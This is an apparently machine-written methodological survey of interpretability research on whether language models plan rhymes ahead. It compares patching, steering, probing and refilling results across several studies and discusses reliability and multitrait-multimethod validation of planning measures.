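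Researchers could also create known cases in language models by training a model to end each paragraph with a word that depends on a cue, and varying where the cue appears. If the cue appears just before the last word, nothing earlier in the text determines that word, so any measure that finds an earlier plan for it is wrong. If the cue appears at the start, the model might still not use it until the last word. Blocking attention to the cue after the first sentence would prevent this. If the model still wrote the right word, it would have to be using stored information, but a good measure would need to distinguish a plan for the word from a copy of the cue.

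## Why studies of rhyming disagree about which models plan

Five studies have looked for planning in rhyming couplets, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues describe planning as universal in language models with at least 1 billion parameters. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one that uses rhyme information stored at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen3 models seldom plan far ahead. Nainani and colleagues conclude that Gemma-2-2B improvises, while Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. A sixth study, by Jacopin, repeats some of the tests on small models.

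| Study | Models | Position | Method | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Injecting features for a word | The line ends in that word | 70 per cent of cases, over 25 poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | Every position before the rhyme | Subtracting features | The next word, a word in between and the rhyme word all change | Never, on one couplet |
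| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Last word of first line | Steering | The line ends in the target rhyme family | All models |
| Maar and colleagues | Same | Line break | Steering | Same | Marked only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
| Maar and colleagues | Same | None | Refilling the last word without the first line | The original rhyme returns more often than chance | All models |
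| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | End of first line | Changing rhyme features | The line ends in the new rhyme | About 40 per cent in the larger models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Same | Same | Refilling the last word under steering | The steered line leads to the new rhyme more often than the original line does | No clear difference |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Line break | Probing | The probe beats one at the start of the second line | Every Gemma-3 model, and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 |
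| Ma and Rui | Same | Line break | Patching | The line ends in the other rhyme | Gemma-3-27B only |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Line break | Patching | Same | 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without patching |

Most of these results are compatible. The studies disagree about what models store at the last word of the first line, and about whether Qwen3 models choose the words of the second line to lead up to the rhyme.

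### The last word and the line break

The sharpest contrast, between planning in every model and planning in one, comes from looking at different positions. Ma and Rui patched both the last word of the first line and the line break after it, using hidden states from a prompt with a different rhyme. When they patched all layers at once, the second line switched to the other rhyme this often, in per cent:

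| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Maar and colleagues found the same pattern with steering. Steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a marked effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B. They also got the same result from steering vectors as from patching in the largest model of each family they tested. The two teams therefore agree about the facts but disagree about whether a rhyme stored at the last word counts as a plan.

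In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word changes the rhyme in early layers but stops working around layer 30, where patching the line break begins to work. The effect at the line break peaks at layer 33, where 63 per cent of lines switch to the other rhyme. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide (48 to 78 per cent) because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent.

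They traced this change to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word did almost nothing, but patching all five together switched 46 per cent of lines. In a stricter version, they let only the influence of the rhyme word pass through these heads, and 57 per cent of lines switched. This was about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

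The prompts rule out two simpler explanations. Each pair of first lines ended in near-synonyms, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain", so the patch could not have worked by changing the topic. The prompts also supplied the first three words of the second line, so the patch could not have worked by inserting a new first word, as Jacopin's injection of "around" did. But supplying those words left the model few others in which to prepare for the rhyme, and the experiment scored only the rhyme.

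Patching the line break may fail because the last word before it still carries the original rhyme and overrides the patch. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information bypasses the line break even in models where steering there works. When they stopped Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word, it still rhymed well, so the line break alone must carry enough information. The same test on Llama-3.1-70B would show whether the model can use the rhyme that probes find at its line break, even though it normally relies on the last word.

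Model size does not explain which models use the line break, since Gemma2 9B does and Llama-3.1-70B apparently does not. A model that does not use the line break could plan just as much by storing its plan at the last word and retrieving it from there. Maar and colleagues note that the models that use the line break also score better on their planning measures, but leave open whether one causes the other.

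Comparing positions also shows that two results agree less than they appear to. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) intervened at each position of a prompt in turn, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and presents the result as a replication of the Claude experiment. The intervention worked at just one position in every model, but in Claude that position was the line break, several words before the rhyme, while in the small models it was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word.

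Jacopin reanalysed 444 combinations of prompt and injected rhyme from these models. In all 247 combinations with a detectable effect, the effect was strongest at that last token. In 25 of 30 draws, injecting a random feature there also raised the probability of the token that feature favoured. A single peak therefore shows where an injection has the most influence on the next token. The peak is evidence of planning only if it occurs well before the word that the injection changes.

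### Readable, usable and strong enough to count

Some of the other conflicts depend on what researchers require as evidence of planning. A probe can predict the coming rhyme from Gemma-3-12B's activations at the line break, but patching those activations never changed the rhyme. Across the Gemma-3 family, the line-break probe's lead over a probe at the start of the second line grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. These results conflict only if a rhyme that can be predicted this way is assumed to be a plan, and Ma and Rui acknowledge that it may be a copy the model doesn't use.

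Jacopin found much the same in Gemma 2 2B. He used pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and so in the rhyme required for the fourth, and patched the hidden state at the line break from one poem into the other. The hidden states there differed measurably, so they reflected which word came just before. Yet replacing the whole state in every layer switched the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The test could detect switching rates down to about 1.4 per cent.

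Whether Qwen3 counts as planning depends on the threshold for success. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the 14-billion-parameter model towards a new rhyme, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time, roughly two-thirds of its normal rate of about 60 per cent. Ma and Rui, patching at the last word, switched 53 per cent of lines in Qwen3-8B and 63 per cent in Qwen3-14B. Different prompts and scoring rules could easily account for the gap between the two studies.

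Results from the smallest models are harder to interpret. Patching the last word switched only 1 per cent of lines to the new rhyme in Qwen3-0.6B, but a model that hardly ever rhymes may represent a new rhyme without producing it. Dividing the steered rate by the model's ordinary rhyme rate would make results easier to compare, if the ordinary rate is high enough to measure reliably.

### A sound or a particular word

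Claude's plan seems to be more specific than anything the open models store. On the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the sound of "grab it", which ends the first line, activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.

They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended in the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after a first line about moonlight, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. Another of their successful examples, written with "rabbit" injected, is "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the 70 per cent may include lines that didn't end in the exact word.

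The 70 per cent figure measures how often Claude can use a word that researchers insert, not how often it plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say that either their tool missed some features or Claude does not always plan. They also chose their detailed examples from cases where the method had worked.

Maar and colleagues had two open models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, continue a line ending in "tight", and steered them at the line break towards either "night" or "light". Both words rhyme with "tight", so storing only the sound would not favor either word. Steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than when they steered between rhyme families. These models seem to store mainly a sound at the line break, along with some information that favors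 particular words with that sound. The experiment used only one test line, so the difference between the two models is uncertain.

Nainani and colleagues count a model as planning only if it plans a particular word, so a model that planned only a sound could fail their test. Jacopin's patching experiment tested for a planned sound and also found no plan at Gemma-2-2B's line break. The contrast with Claude therefore probably reflects a real difference between the models. It does not show that Gemma-2-2B never prepares for a rhyme, because Nainani and colleagues tested only one couplet and their features covered only the feed-forward steps. Maar and colleagues found above-chance refilling in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, so Gemma-2-2B might well pass the refilling test.

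### Is the last word a plan or a reminder?

Steering at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme in almost every model that can rhyme, so the number of models researchers credit with planning depends largely on how they interpret this result. Suppose the first line ends in "fright", a researcher steers that word's hidden state towards the rhyme family of "fear", and the second line ends in "appear". The steering may have replaced a plan to end the second line with a word like "night". But the hidden state may have contained only a record of the word the model had just read, which the model could use later when it generated the rhyme. In that case, steering has much the same effect as replacing "fright" in the prompt with a word that rhymes with "fear".

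The layers where these interventions work favour the second explanation. Maar and colleagues report that last-word steering is most effective in lower layers, and Ma and Rui's examples include successful patches in the first three layers. In layers this early, the hidden state of "fright" probably contains little more than the word itself. Changing that state would affect any later step that looks the word up, including one that does so only at the end of the second line.

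Hanna and Ameisen found such a step in Qwen3. Near the end of the second line, some features become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line to retrieve the rhyme. Boosting these features near the start of the second line made most of the models rhyme more than two tokens early. Suppressing them cut the rhyme rate below 20 per cent on couplets where the models had always rhymed. The models seem to keep the required sound available and retrieve it late in the line.

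Changes earlier in the line would suggest that the model does more than retrieve the rhyme at the last word. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma2 9B from the rhyme family of "wing" to that of "night", "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". A model that used the first line only when choosing the last word would not have changed "where true joy" to "bathed in a golden". But it could have retrieved the record earlier and used it to choose those words, which would be backward planning even if the last word of the first line held only a record. The steering vector may also carry some of the average meaning of words such as "light" and "night", which could make golden imagery more likely even if the model isn't preparing a rhyme.

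The evidence of a plan is better at Gemma2 9B's line break. Maar and colleagues found a feature that is active on words rhyming with "night" and again at the line break after the first line. In a sample of 100 couplets, it was not active at the line break after the second line, even though that line also ended in the rhyme. The feature was active at a line break only when a rhyme was still due, so it does more than record the last sound.

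This feature can also control the rhyme. On one prompt, steering at the line break with the difference between it and a feature for words like "deep" produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 lines. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responded to the rhyming words but not to the line break, which is consistent with steering failing there.

Gemma-3-27B's patching score is weaker evidence of planning than it appears, because the model may simply be copying information about the sound from one position to another. Three of the five heads direct at least 95 per cent of their attention from the line break to the rhyme word, and patching feed-forward outputs at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. Copying is a harder explanation to apply to the "rabbit" features in Claude, because "rabbit" does not appear in the first line.

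Poems with alternating rhymes would help to distinguish a plan for the next rhyme from a record of the last word. In a couplet, both would contain the same sound, because the second line has to rhyme with the first. In a four-line poem where the second and fourth lines rhyme, a record of the last word after the third line would contain that line's end sound, but a plan for the fourth line would contain the second line's.

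A researcher could write pairs of such poems that differ only in the last word of the second line, then patch the activations at the line break after the third line from one poem into the other. If the fourth line switched to the other rhyme, the model must have brought the second line's sound forward to that line break before writing the fourth line. This test requires a model that rhymes reliably in this form. Jacopin found that Llama 3.2 1B rhymed at most 8 per cent of the time even in four-line poems made of two couplets.

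### Opposite answers about backward planning

Matching positions does not resolve the disagreement over Qwen3. Maar and colleagues' refilling test removes the first line, and every model still beat chance, including the Qwen3 models. Hanna and Ameisen kept a rhyme signal in place through steering and found no advantage for lines written for the new rhyme.

Topic could explain some of the first result. But Maar and colleagues also refilled lines written under steering. The refilled words belonged to the new rhyme family almost as often as those in unsteered lines belonged to the original one, even though the first line's topic still suited the old rhyme. That topic cannot explain this result, but the meaning carried by the steering vector might. The result is therefore fairly good evidence of preparation, but not conclusive.

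The preparation may cover only a word or two. In "bathed in a golden light", "golden" alone makes "light" a likely ending. Refilling would then succeed even if the model had written the rest of the line without regard to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such short-range preparation in a minority of Qwen3 couplets, including a feature for "night" that was active before the model finished "in the night". Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads, which usually matter only towards the end of the line. These researchers may therefore agree about what the models do but disagree about whether preparing for a single word counts as backward planning.

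Steering can also hide preparation that is really there. Suppose the words of a prepared line triple the odds of the new rhyme. These figures are invented:

| Rhyme signal during refilling | Unprepared line | Prepared line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Gives every couplet a 40 per cent chance | 40 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Gives 40 per cent of couplets a 95 per cent chance and the rest a 2 per cent chance | 39 per cent | 43 per cent |

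In the middle row, a test under steering would easily detect the preparation. In the last row, the test would probably miss it, because the signal alone almost determines the outcome for each couplet, leaving little for the words of the line to change. An average success rate of 40 per cent is compatible with both rows.

The last row may apply to Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so their steering may have worked on some couplets and barely affected others. In the couplets it barely affected, the model would not have prepared the steered line for the new rhyme, which would shrink the difference further. They also used greedy decoding, which hides near misses. Publishing the probability of the new rhyme for each couplet would show whether successes and failures were as clear-cut as this explanation requires.

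The baseline is misleading in another of their comparisons, which appears to favour preparation. With steering turned off, the model produced the original rhyme about 60 per cent of the time from lines written under steering, and nearly 100 per cent of the time from the original lines. Hanna and Ameisen had selected couplets in which the model rhymed, so the original lines were almost certain to lead to the rhyme. A fairer baseline would use new second lines, sampled without steering from the same first lines and kept whether or not they rhyme.

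### An experiment to settle the disagreement

The two tests differ in whether the first line is present, whether researchers steer the model, and which lines they compare. A better experiment would change these one at a time, using natural prompts to create the different rhymes. Qwen3-14B is the obvious model to start with because the dispute concerns its family and it rhymes often enough to be tested.

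1. Write several hundred pairs of first lines that differ only in a near-synonym at the end, such as "fright" and "fear", and use many different words for each rhyme.
2. Sample second lines after both versions, and keep those that fail to rhyme.
3. Cut the last word from each second line. Make further copies with the last two, three and four words removed.
4. Have the model complete every copy after each of the two first lines and with no first line at all. Record the probability that the completed line ends in each rhyme, using repeated samples where more than one word is missing.
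5. Repeat the procedure with a request for an unrhymed second line.

For each pair, the advantage of a prepared line is

$$A=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of a rhyme with "fear" in a line written after "fear", and $p_0$ is its probability in a line written after "fright". If these are 11 and 4 per cent, $A$ is about 1.1. Log odds make the conditions easier to compare, because the same preparation can produce very different changes in percentage points, as the table above shows.

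The unrhymed lines control for meaning. "Fear" and "fright" have slightly different associations, which might lead to different endings even when no rhyme is needed. Only the part of $A$ that exceeds its value for unrhymed lines would count as backward planning for the rhyme.

| Result, after subtracting the unrhymed control | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| $A$ is near zero throughout | The original refilling scores reflected topic or word associations |
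| $A$ is positive with one word removed but near zero with two or more | The model prepares only for the last word |
| $A$ stays positive with three or four words removed | The model prepares for the rhyme over much of the line |
| $A$ is positive without a first line but near zero with one | The rhyme signal overrides the preparation |

One could then apply Hanna and Ameisen's steering to the same lines. If $A$ were positive with natural first lines but fell to about zero under steering, their null result would reflect the intervention more than it reflects Qwen3. If $A$ were near zero in both cases, their conclusion would be much stronger.

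The experiment needs far more than five pairs. A researcher would need about 220 independent lines in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 4 and 11 per cent. Lines sampled from the same first line are not independent, because they share its wording and rhyme, so it would be more useful to sample a few lines from each of hundreds of different pairs than hundreds of lines from each of a handful.

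## Measuring repeatability and building the correlation matrix

Two valid measures of planning will correlate only weakly if both are noisy. A researcher therefore needs to check how repeatable each score is before concluding that patching and refilling measure different things.

### How much of a score repeats

If a model's observed score $X$ is its true score $T$ plus a random error $E$, reliability is the share of the variance between models that comes from their true scores:

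$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

Researchers cannot observe $T$, so they measure every model twice and correlate the two sets of scores. Xiao and colleagues distinguish scoring the same text again from comparing scores on different parts of the test set. A rhyme count based on a pronouncing dictionary is perfectly repeatable in the first sense, because the same text always gets the same count, but it may still depend heavily on which first lines the researcher chose.

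Repeating a run with the same prompts and newly sampled text leaves a similar gap, because it captures variation from sampling but not from the choice of prompts. With greedy decoding, which Hanna and Ameisen used, a second run produces the same text again.

Split halves capture both kinds of error. The researcher divides the prompts into two random halves, scores every model on each half, and correlates the results. Each half is noisier than the full test because it has fewer prompts, and the Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

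$$r_{\text{full}}=\frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}.$$

If refilling scores from the two halves correlate at 0.54, the reliability of the full test is about 0.70. If patching scores correlate at 0.43, the full test's reliability is about 0.60. One split may give a high correlation by chance, so it is better to average over many splits. Near-identical prompts should stay in the same half, or the correlation will be too high.

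Reliability also affects how far apart two models' scores must be before the difference means much. The typical error in a score is the standard deviation of scores across models multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\text{reliability}}$. If refilling scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a reliability of 0.70, the typical error is 5.5 points. The typical error in the difference between two models' scores is larger, at 7.7 points, because both scores contain error.

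These figures apply only to the models tested, because the same test looks less reliable on models that hardly differ in planning.

### Why prompts count and samples do not

Maar and colleagues' 1,000 couplets for each rhyme family continue only 20 first lines, so they are worth far less than 1,000 independent observations. When every model gets the same prompts, the reliability of the average is

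$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m}+\sigma^2_{mp}/n_p+\sigma^2_{s}/(n_p n_s)},$$

where $n_p$ is the number of prompts and $n_s$ the number of samples per prompt. The variance $\sigma^2_m$ is between models, $\sigma^2_{mp}$ arises because some prompts suit some models better than others, and $\sigma^2_s$ comes from sampling. A prompt that is equally hard for every model lowers all the scores alike, so it does not appear in the formula.

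Suppose the three variances are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.20. These values are invented, but they would be plausible for a test that models pass about half the time. A researcher who can afford 1,000 samples per model could spend them in several ways:

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.96 |

Extra samples from the same first line shrink only the last term, which is already tiny. The independent units are therefore the prompts or, in a patching experiment, the pairs of donor and recipient prompts. Treating the samples as independent makes results look too precise. In this example, the standard error of one model's success rate is 4.7 points with 20 prompts, but the usual formula for 1,000 independent samples would give 1.5.

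Even prompts and pairs may overlap. The 20 pairs of rhyme families in *What's the plan?* use only ten families, each appearing in four pairs. If "-ight" is unusually easy to steer towards, the results for several pairs will rise together. To estimate uncertainty, a researcher can repeatedly redraw whole families or whole prompts, keeping all their samples, and recompute the score each time.

Probes and steering vectors add measurement error, because a probe depends on its random starting values and a steering vector depends on the lines used to compute it. Maar and colleagues computed each rhyme vector from 85 lines per rhyme family. In their tests on Gemma 3 models, using more lines mainly helped the less capable models, so the vectors probably add more error to the scores of weaker models. Recomputing the vectors from different lines would show how much error they add.

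### Choosing the best layer

Maar and colleagues steered rhymes at the layer and position that worked best, as in their noun experiment, but this time they chose these separately for each model and pair of rhyme families. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a statistical review, uses the term "double dipping" for making such a choice and reporting the result on the same data.

The inflation can be large. Suppose a researcher steers at each of 30 layers, steering works equally well at all of them, and each estimate has an independent error of 4.7 points. The highest estimate will then exceed the true value by about 9.6 points on average. In practice the inflation would be smaller, since estimates for neighbouring layers tend to err in the same direction. It is also larger for models with noisier scores or more layers, so it does not cancel out when a researcher compares models.

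Studies in other fields have measured the effect. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probed networks trained on recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer on separate validation data instead of the test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer that had seemed better than the network's output turned out to be worse. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), picking the best of ten classifiers on test data raised the average score by 0.040, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a less clear measure of inflation because the baseline was a classifier picked at random, and some of the ten were presumably better than others.

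Two recent studies chose their layers and steering directions without using the final evaluation data. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, fixed the layer in advance, at about 44 per cent of each model's depth. They then chose the best steering direction on one held-out set and tested it on a second. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose its probing layer by cross-validation within the training data. For patching, both prompts in a pair have to stay in the same set.

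Researchers should also make the choice separately for each method. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was either one of the best for probing or lay further towards the difference between the two classes' averages. Steering with a direction found by a probe may therefore give a weak score even when the model uses the information. A low correlation between probing and steering would then partly reflect the reuse of the probe's direction.

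### Correcting a correlation for noise

Once both reliabilities are known, a researcher can estimate how strongly the true scores correlate:

$$r_{\text{true}}=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}},$$

where $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities. This is the correction for attenuation. Suppose refilling and patching scores correlate 0.42, and their reliabilities are 0.70 and 0.60. The denominator is $\sqrt{0.42}=0.65$, and 0.42 divided by 0.65 is also about 0.65. (The two figures match only because 0.42 happens to be 0.70 times 0.60.)

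Xiao and colleagues note that the denominator is the highest correlation to expect between two noisy scores, even when their true scores agree perfectly. An observed correlation of 0.42 is therefore about two-thirds of the highest value to expect from these measures.

Corrected correlations are easy to overinterpret. With 23 models, an observed correlation of 0.42 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.71. Dividing both ends by 0.65 to correct for unreliability gives 0.01 to 1.09, which includes impossible values above 1 and still leaves out the uncertainty in the reliabilities.

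The result also depends on which reliability estimate the researcher uses. If repeated runs on the same prompts gave a reliability of 0.95 for both measures, the corrected value would be only 0.44, although the choice of prompts might still be adding a lot of noise.

The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If both scores use the same first lines, or the same steering vector, one odd line can raise or lower both. The correction then magnifies a correlation that is partly due to shared error. Using different prompts for each measure avoids most of this, and papers should report the uncorrected correlation beside the corrected one.

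### Correlations across models, across prompts and within models

A correlation between two planning scores can answer different questions, depending on what the researcher correlates across:

| Correlated across | What a high correlation means | What could produce it without planning |
|---|---|---|
| Models, with one average score each | Models that do well on one measure do well on the other | Larger models do better at most things |
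| Prompts, averaged over models | Prompts that give high scores on one measure do so on the other | Some rhymes are easier than others |
| Prompts within one model | The two measures agree about where this model plans | Some rhymes are easier for this model |

Pooling every combination of prompt and model mixes these questions. For example, a large model might score about 60 per cent on refilling and 50 per cent on patching, while a small one scores 20 and 10. Even if success on refilling is unrelated to success on patching across prompts within each model, the pooled correlation will be positive, because the large model supplies most of the high scores on both measures. Subtracting each model's average on each measure from its scores removes this difference between models.

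*EviDial* (2026), a study of automated depression assessment, shows how much centring can change a correlation matrix. It treated nine symptoms as traits and five protocols as methods. The average correlation was 0.738 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol. Subtracting each participant's mean lowered these to 0.620 and −0.069. The subtraction itself causes part of the second drop, because each participant's symptom scores must then average zero and so cannot all be high together.

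In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two personality questionnaires under 1,250 variations of the prompt. They then correlated the two sets of scores across the variations, separately for each model. This tests whether the questionnaires distinguish the characters one model can play, but not whether they distinguish one model from another. The variations used only 50 short biographies, so they are far from 1,250 independent cases.

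A full correlation matrix covering both planning and goal-directedness has to be computed across models, because the two constructs are measured on different prompts, such as rhyming couplets for planning and mazes for goal-directedness. Correlations within a single model are still useful for comparing several measures of backward planning on the same sentences.

### Nine measures for one matrix

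Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix requires every construct to be measured by every method. For backward planning, goal-directedness and general language ability, the nine measures might be:

| Construct | Behavioural | Distributional | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward planning | How far refilled rhymes exceed chance | How much likelier "an" is before "accountant" than before "biologist" | How much ablating the noun's features lowers the probability of "an", beyond ablating random features |
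| Goal-directedness | Everitt and colleagues' ratio on block-building tasks | MacDermott and colleagues' score, from the probabilities of moves in a grid | How often the agent heads for a new goal after patching from a grid with that goal |
| General language ability | Share of unrelated questions answered correctly | Average log probability of ordinary text, per character | How often a factual answer changes to fit a patched-in subject |

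The intervention column is the hardest to fill, because Arghal and colleagues' patches changed the agent's move only when they replaced every layer. The last cell is an odd measure of language ability, because it depends on how well patching works in a given model as well as on what the model knows. But it will help show whether models that respond strongly to patching score high on all three intervention measures.

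Nine measures have 36 pairwise correlations. Nine of these are convergent correlations, which compare the same construct under different methods. Another nine compare different constructs under the same method, and the remaining 18 compare different constructs under different methods.

### Applying Campbell and Fiske's criteria

The values in the matrix below are invented. The first letter of each label gives the property measured (P for backward planning, G for goal-directedness, A for general ability), and the second gives the method (b for behavioural, d for distributional, i for intervention). Reliabilities are in brackets and convergent correlations are in bold.

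| | Pb | Gb | Ab | Pd | Gd | Ad | Pi | Gi | Ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pb | (0.80) | | | | | | | | |
| Gb | 0.26 | (0.70) | | | | | | | |
| Ab | 0.42 | 0.31 | (0.95) | | | | | | |
| Pd | **0.60** | 0.16 | 0.34 | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Gd | 0.17 | **0.49** | 0.25 | 0.28 | (0.75) | | | | |
| Ad | 0.36 | 0.25 | **0.81** | 0.43 | 0.37 | (0.96) | | | |
| Pi | **0.48** | 0.13 | 0.27 | **0.45** | 0.13 | 0.27 | (0.88) | | |
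| Gi | 0.14 | **0.42** | 0.22 | 0.14 | **0.42** | 0.22 | 0.60 | (0.87) | |
| Ai | 0.20 | 0.14 | **0.45** | 0.19 | 0.14 | **0.45** | 0.64 | 0.61 | (0.82) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which used such a matrix to assess ergonomic tests, starts its list of criteria with the reliabilities. They should be the highest values in the matrix, and here they broadly are: only Ab and Ad, at 0.81, correlate more highly than some of the other measures repeat. Campbell and Fiske then set four criteria for the correlations:

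1. **The convergent correlations are clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.** They range from 0.42 to 0.81, so the matrix passes.
2. **Each convergent correlation exceeds those that share neither construct nor method, in its own row and column of the block for those two methods.** For Pb and Pi, 0.48 has to exceed 0.14, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.27. It does, and so do the other eight.
3. **Each convergent correlation exceeds those between different constructs measured by the same method.** For Pb and Pd, 0.60 exceeds all four of its competitors. But the 0.48 between Pb and Pi is below the 0.60 between Pi and Gi and the 0.64 between Pi and Ai. The matrix fails.
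4. **The constructs relate to one another in a similar pattern whatever the method.** Planning correlates more with ability than with goal-directedness in every block, so the matrix passes.

All the failures of the third criterion involve intervention measures. A model's intervention score for planning predicts its intervention score for general ability better than it predicts either of the other planning scores. Most likely, the intervention scores largely reflect how readily a model responds to altered activations. Differences in reliability do not explain the failure, since the correlation between Pi and Ai (0.75) is still higher than the correlation between Pb and Pi (0.57) after both are corrected for attenuation.

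A researcher who had measured only planning would have seen correlations of 0.60, 0.48 and 0.45 among three quite different methods and might well have called the measures valid. The problem appears only when the same methods are also used to measure something other than planning.

### How many models the matrix needs

*What's the plan?* covers 23 models. If two scores correlate 0.5 across that many models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.76. The usual calculation converts the correlation $r$ to $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N-3}$ for $N$ models. Here $z$ is 0.55 and its standard error is 0.22, and converting $0.55\pm0.44$ back to correlations gives the interval.

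Even this is optimistic, because it treats the models as independent. The 23 models in *What's the plan?* come from four families, and 22 of them form 11 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Counting each pair as one case leaves 12 cases, and the interval becomes −0.10 to 0.83. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* accounts for this by resampling whole families when it estimates uncertainty. Its 53 models are also much better spread, across 31 families.

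The discriminant criteria need still more data because they compare one correlation with another. In the invented matrix, the failure for Pb and Pi depends on the difference between 0.48 and 0.64. With 23 independent models, a difference that large could easily arise by chance ($p\approx0.45$). A study would need about 270 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The second and third criteria together also require 72 comparisons, so even sound measures will fail some of them in a small sample.

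There may not be 270 suitable and reasonably independent models with open weights. Extra training checkpoints add little unless they come from different runs. It is more practical to make each score as reliable as possible, choose models that differ widely in planning, and report intervals instead of counting passes and failures. A method effect as large as the one in the invented matrix would then appear as a consistent pattern across several correlations, even if no single comparison was conclusive.

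### Matrices for language models

Xiao and colleagues built a correlation matrix from three experts' ratings of summaries by 17 models. The experts rated four qualities, including coherence, relevance and fluency. Different experts' coherence ratings correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, but the same expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated almost as highly, at 0.65 to 0.71, so the two ratings may largely measure the same thing. G-Eval, which uses a language model to rate text, separated the qualities less well. Its coherence scores correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings and 0.75 with their fluency ratings.

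Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide a larger example in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. They had language models play 75 characters and public figures, and measured six personality traits in three ways. The model filled in a questionnaire in character, chose between courses of action in everyday situations, and answered open questions that another language model scored. Four models played each persona from five kinds of description, which gave 20 matrices and 360 tests.

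Convergent correlations averaged 0.73 and were significantly above zero in 99 per cent of tests. They exceeded correlations between different traits measured by different methods in 79 per cent of tests, and correlations between different traits measured by the same method in 71 per cent. All three conditions held in 68 per cent of tests on this dataset, and in 75 and 63 per cent on two others.

The results behind this average varied widely between traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met every condition in every test, but creative imagination met the last condition in only 18 per cent of tests. One of the five descriptions given to the model also stated the persona's traits outright, which must have made agreement easier. The 360 tests are not independent because they reuse the same 75 personas, so Zhang and colleagues treat the persona as the unit when they estimate uncertainty.

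Their matrices correlate scores across personas within a model, so they do not show that the three methods would rank different models the same way. All three profiles also come from the same model, whose general style may make them more similar. The behavioural scores agreed less with outside ratings of the personas than with the model's own questionnaire answers (0.57 against 0.80 for the situations, and 0.52 against 0.71 for the open questions). Noise in the outside ratings could explain some of that gap.

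*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) computes correlations across models, as a planning study would have to. Each of the 25 models answered a 300-item questionnaire 30 times. The items were about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Contreras gave the repeated runs fractional weights so that each model counted once. The answers formed five scales, each with a reliability of at least 0.93.

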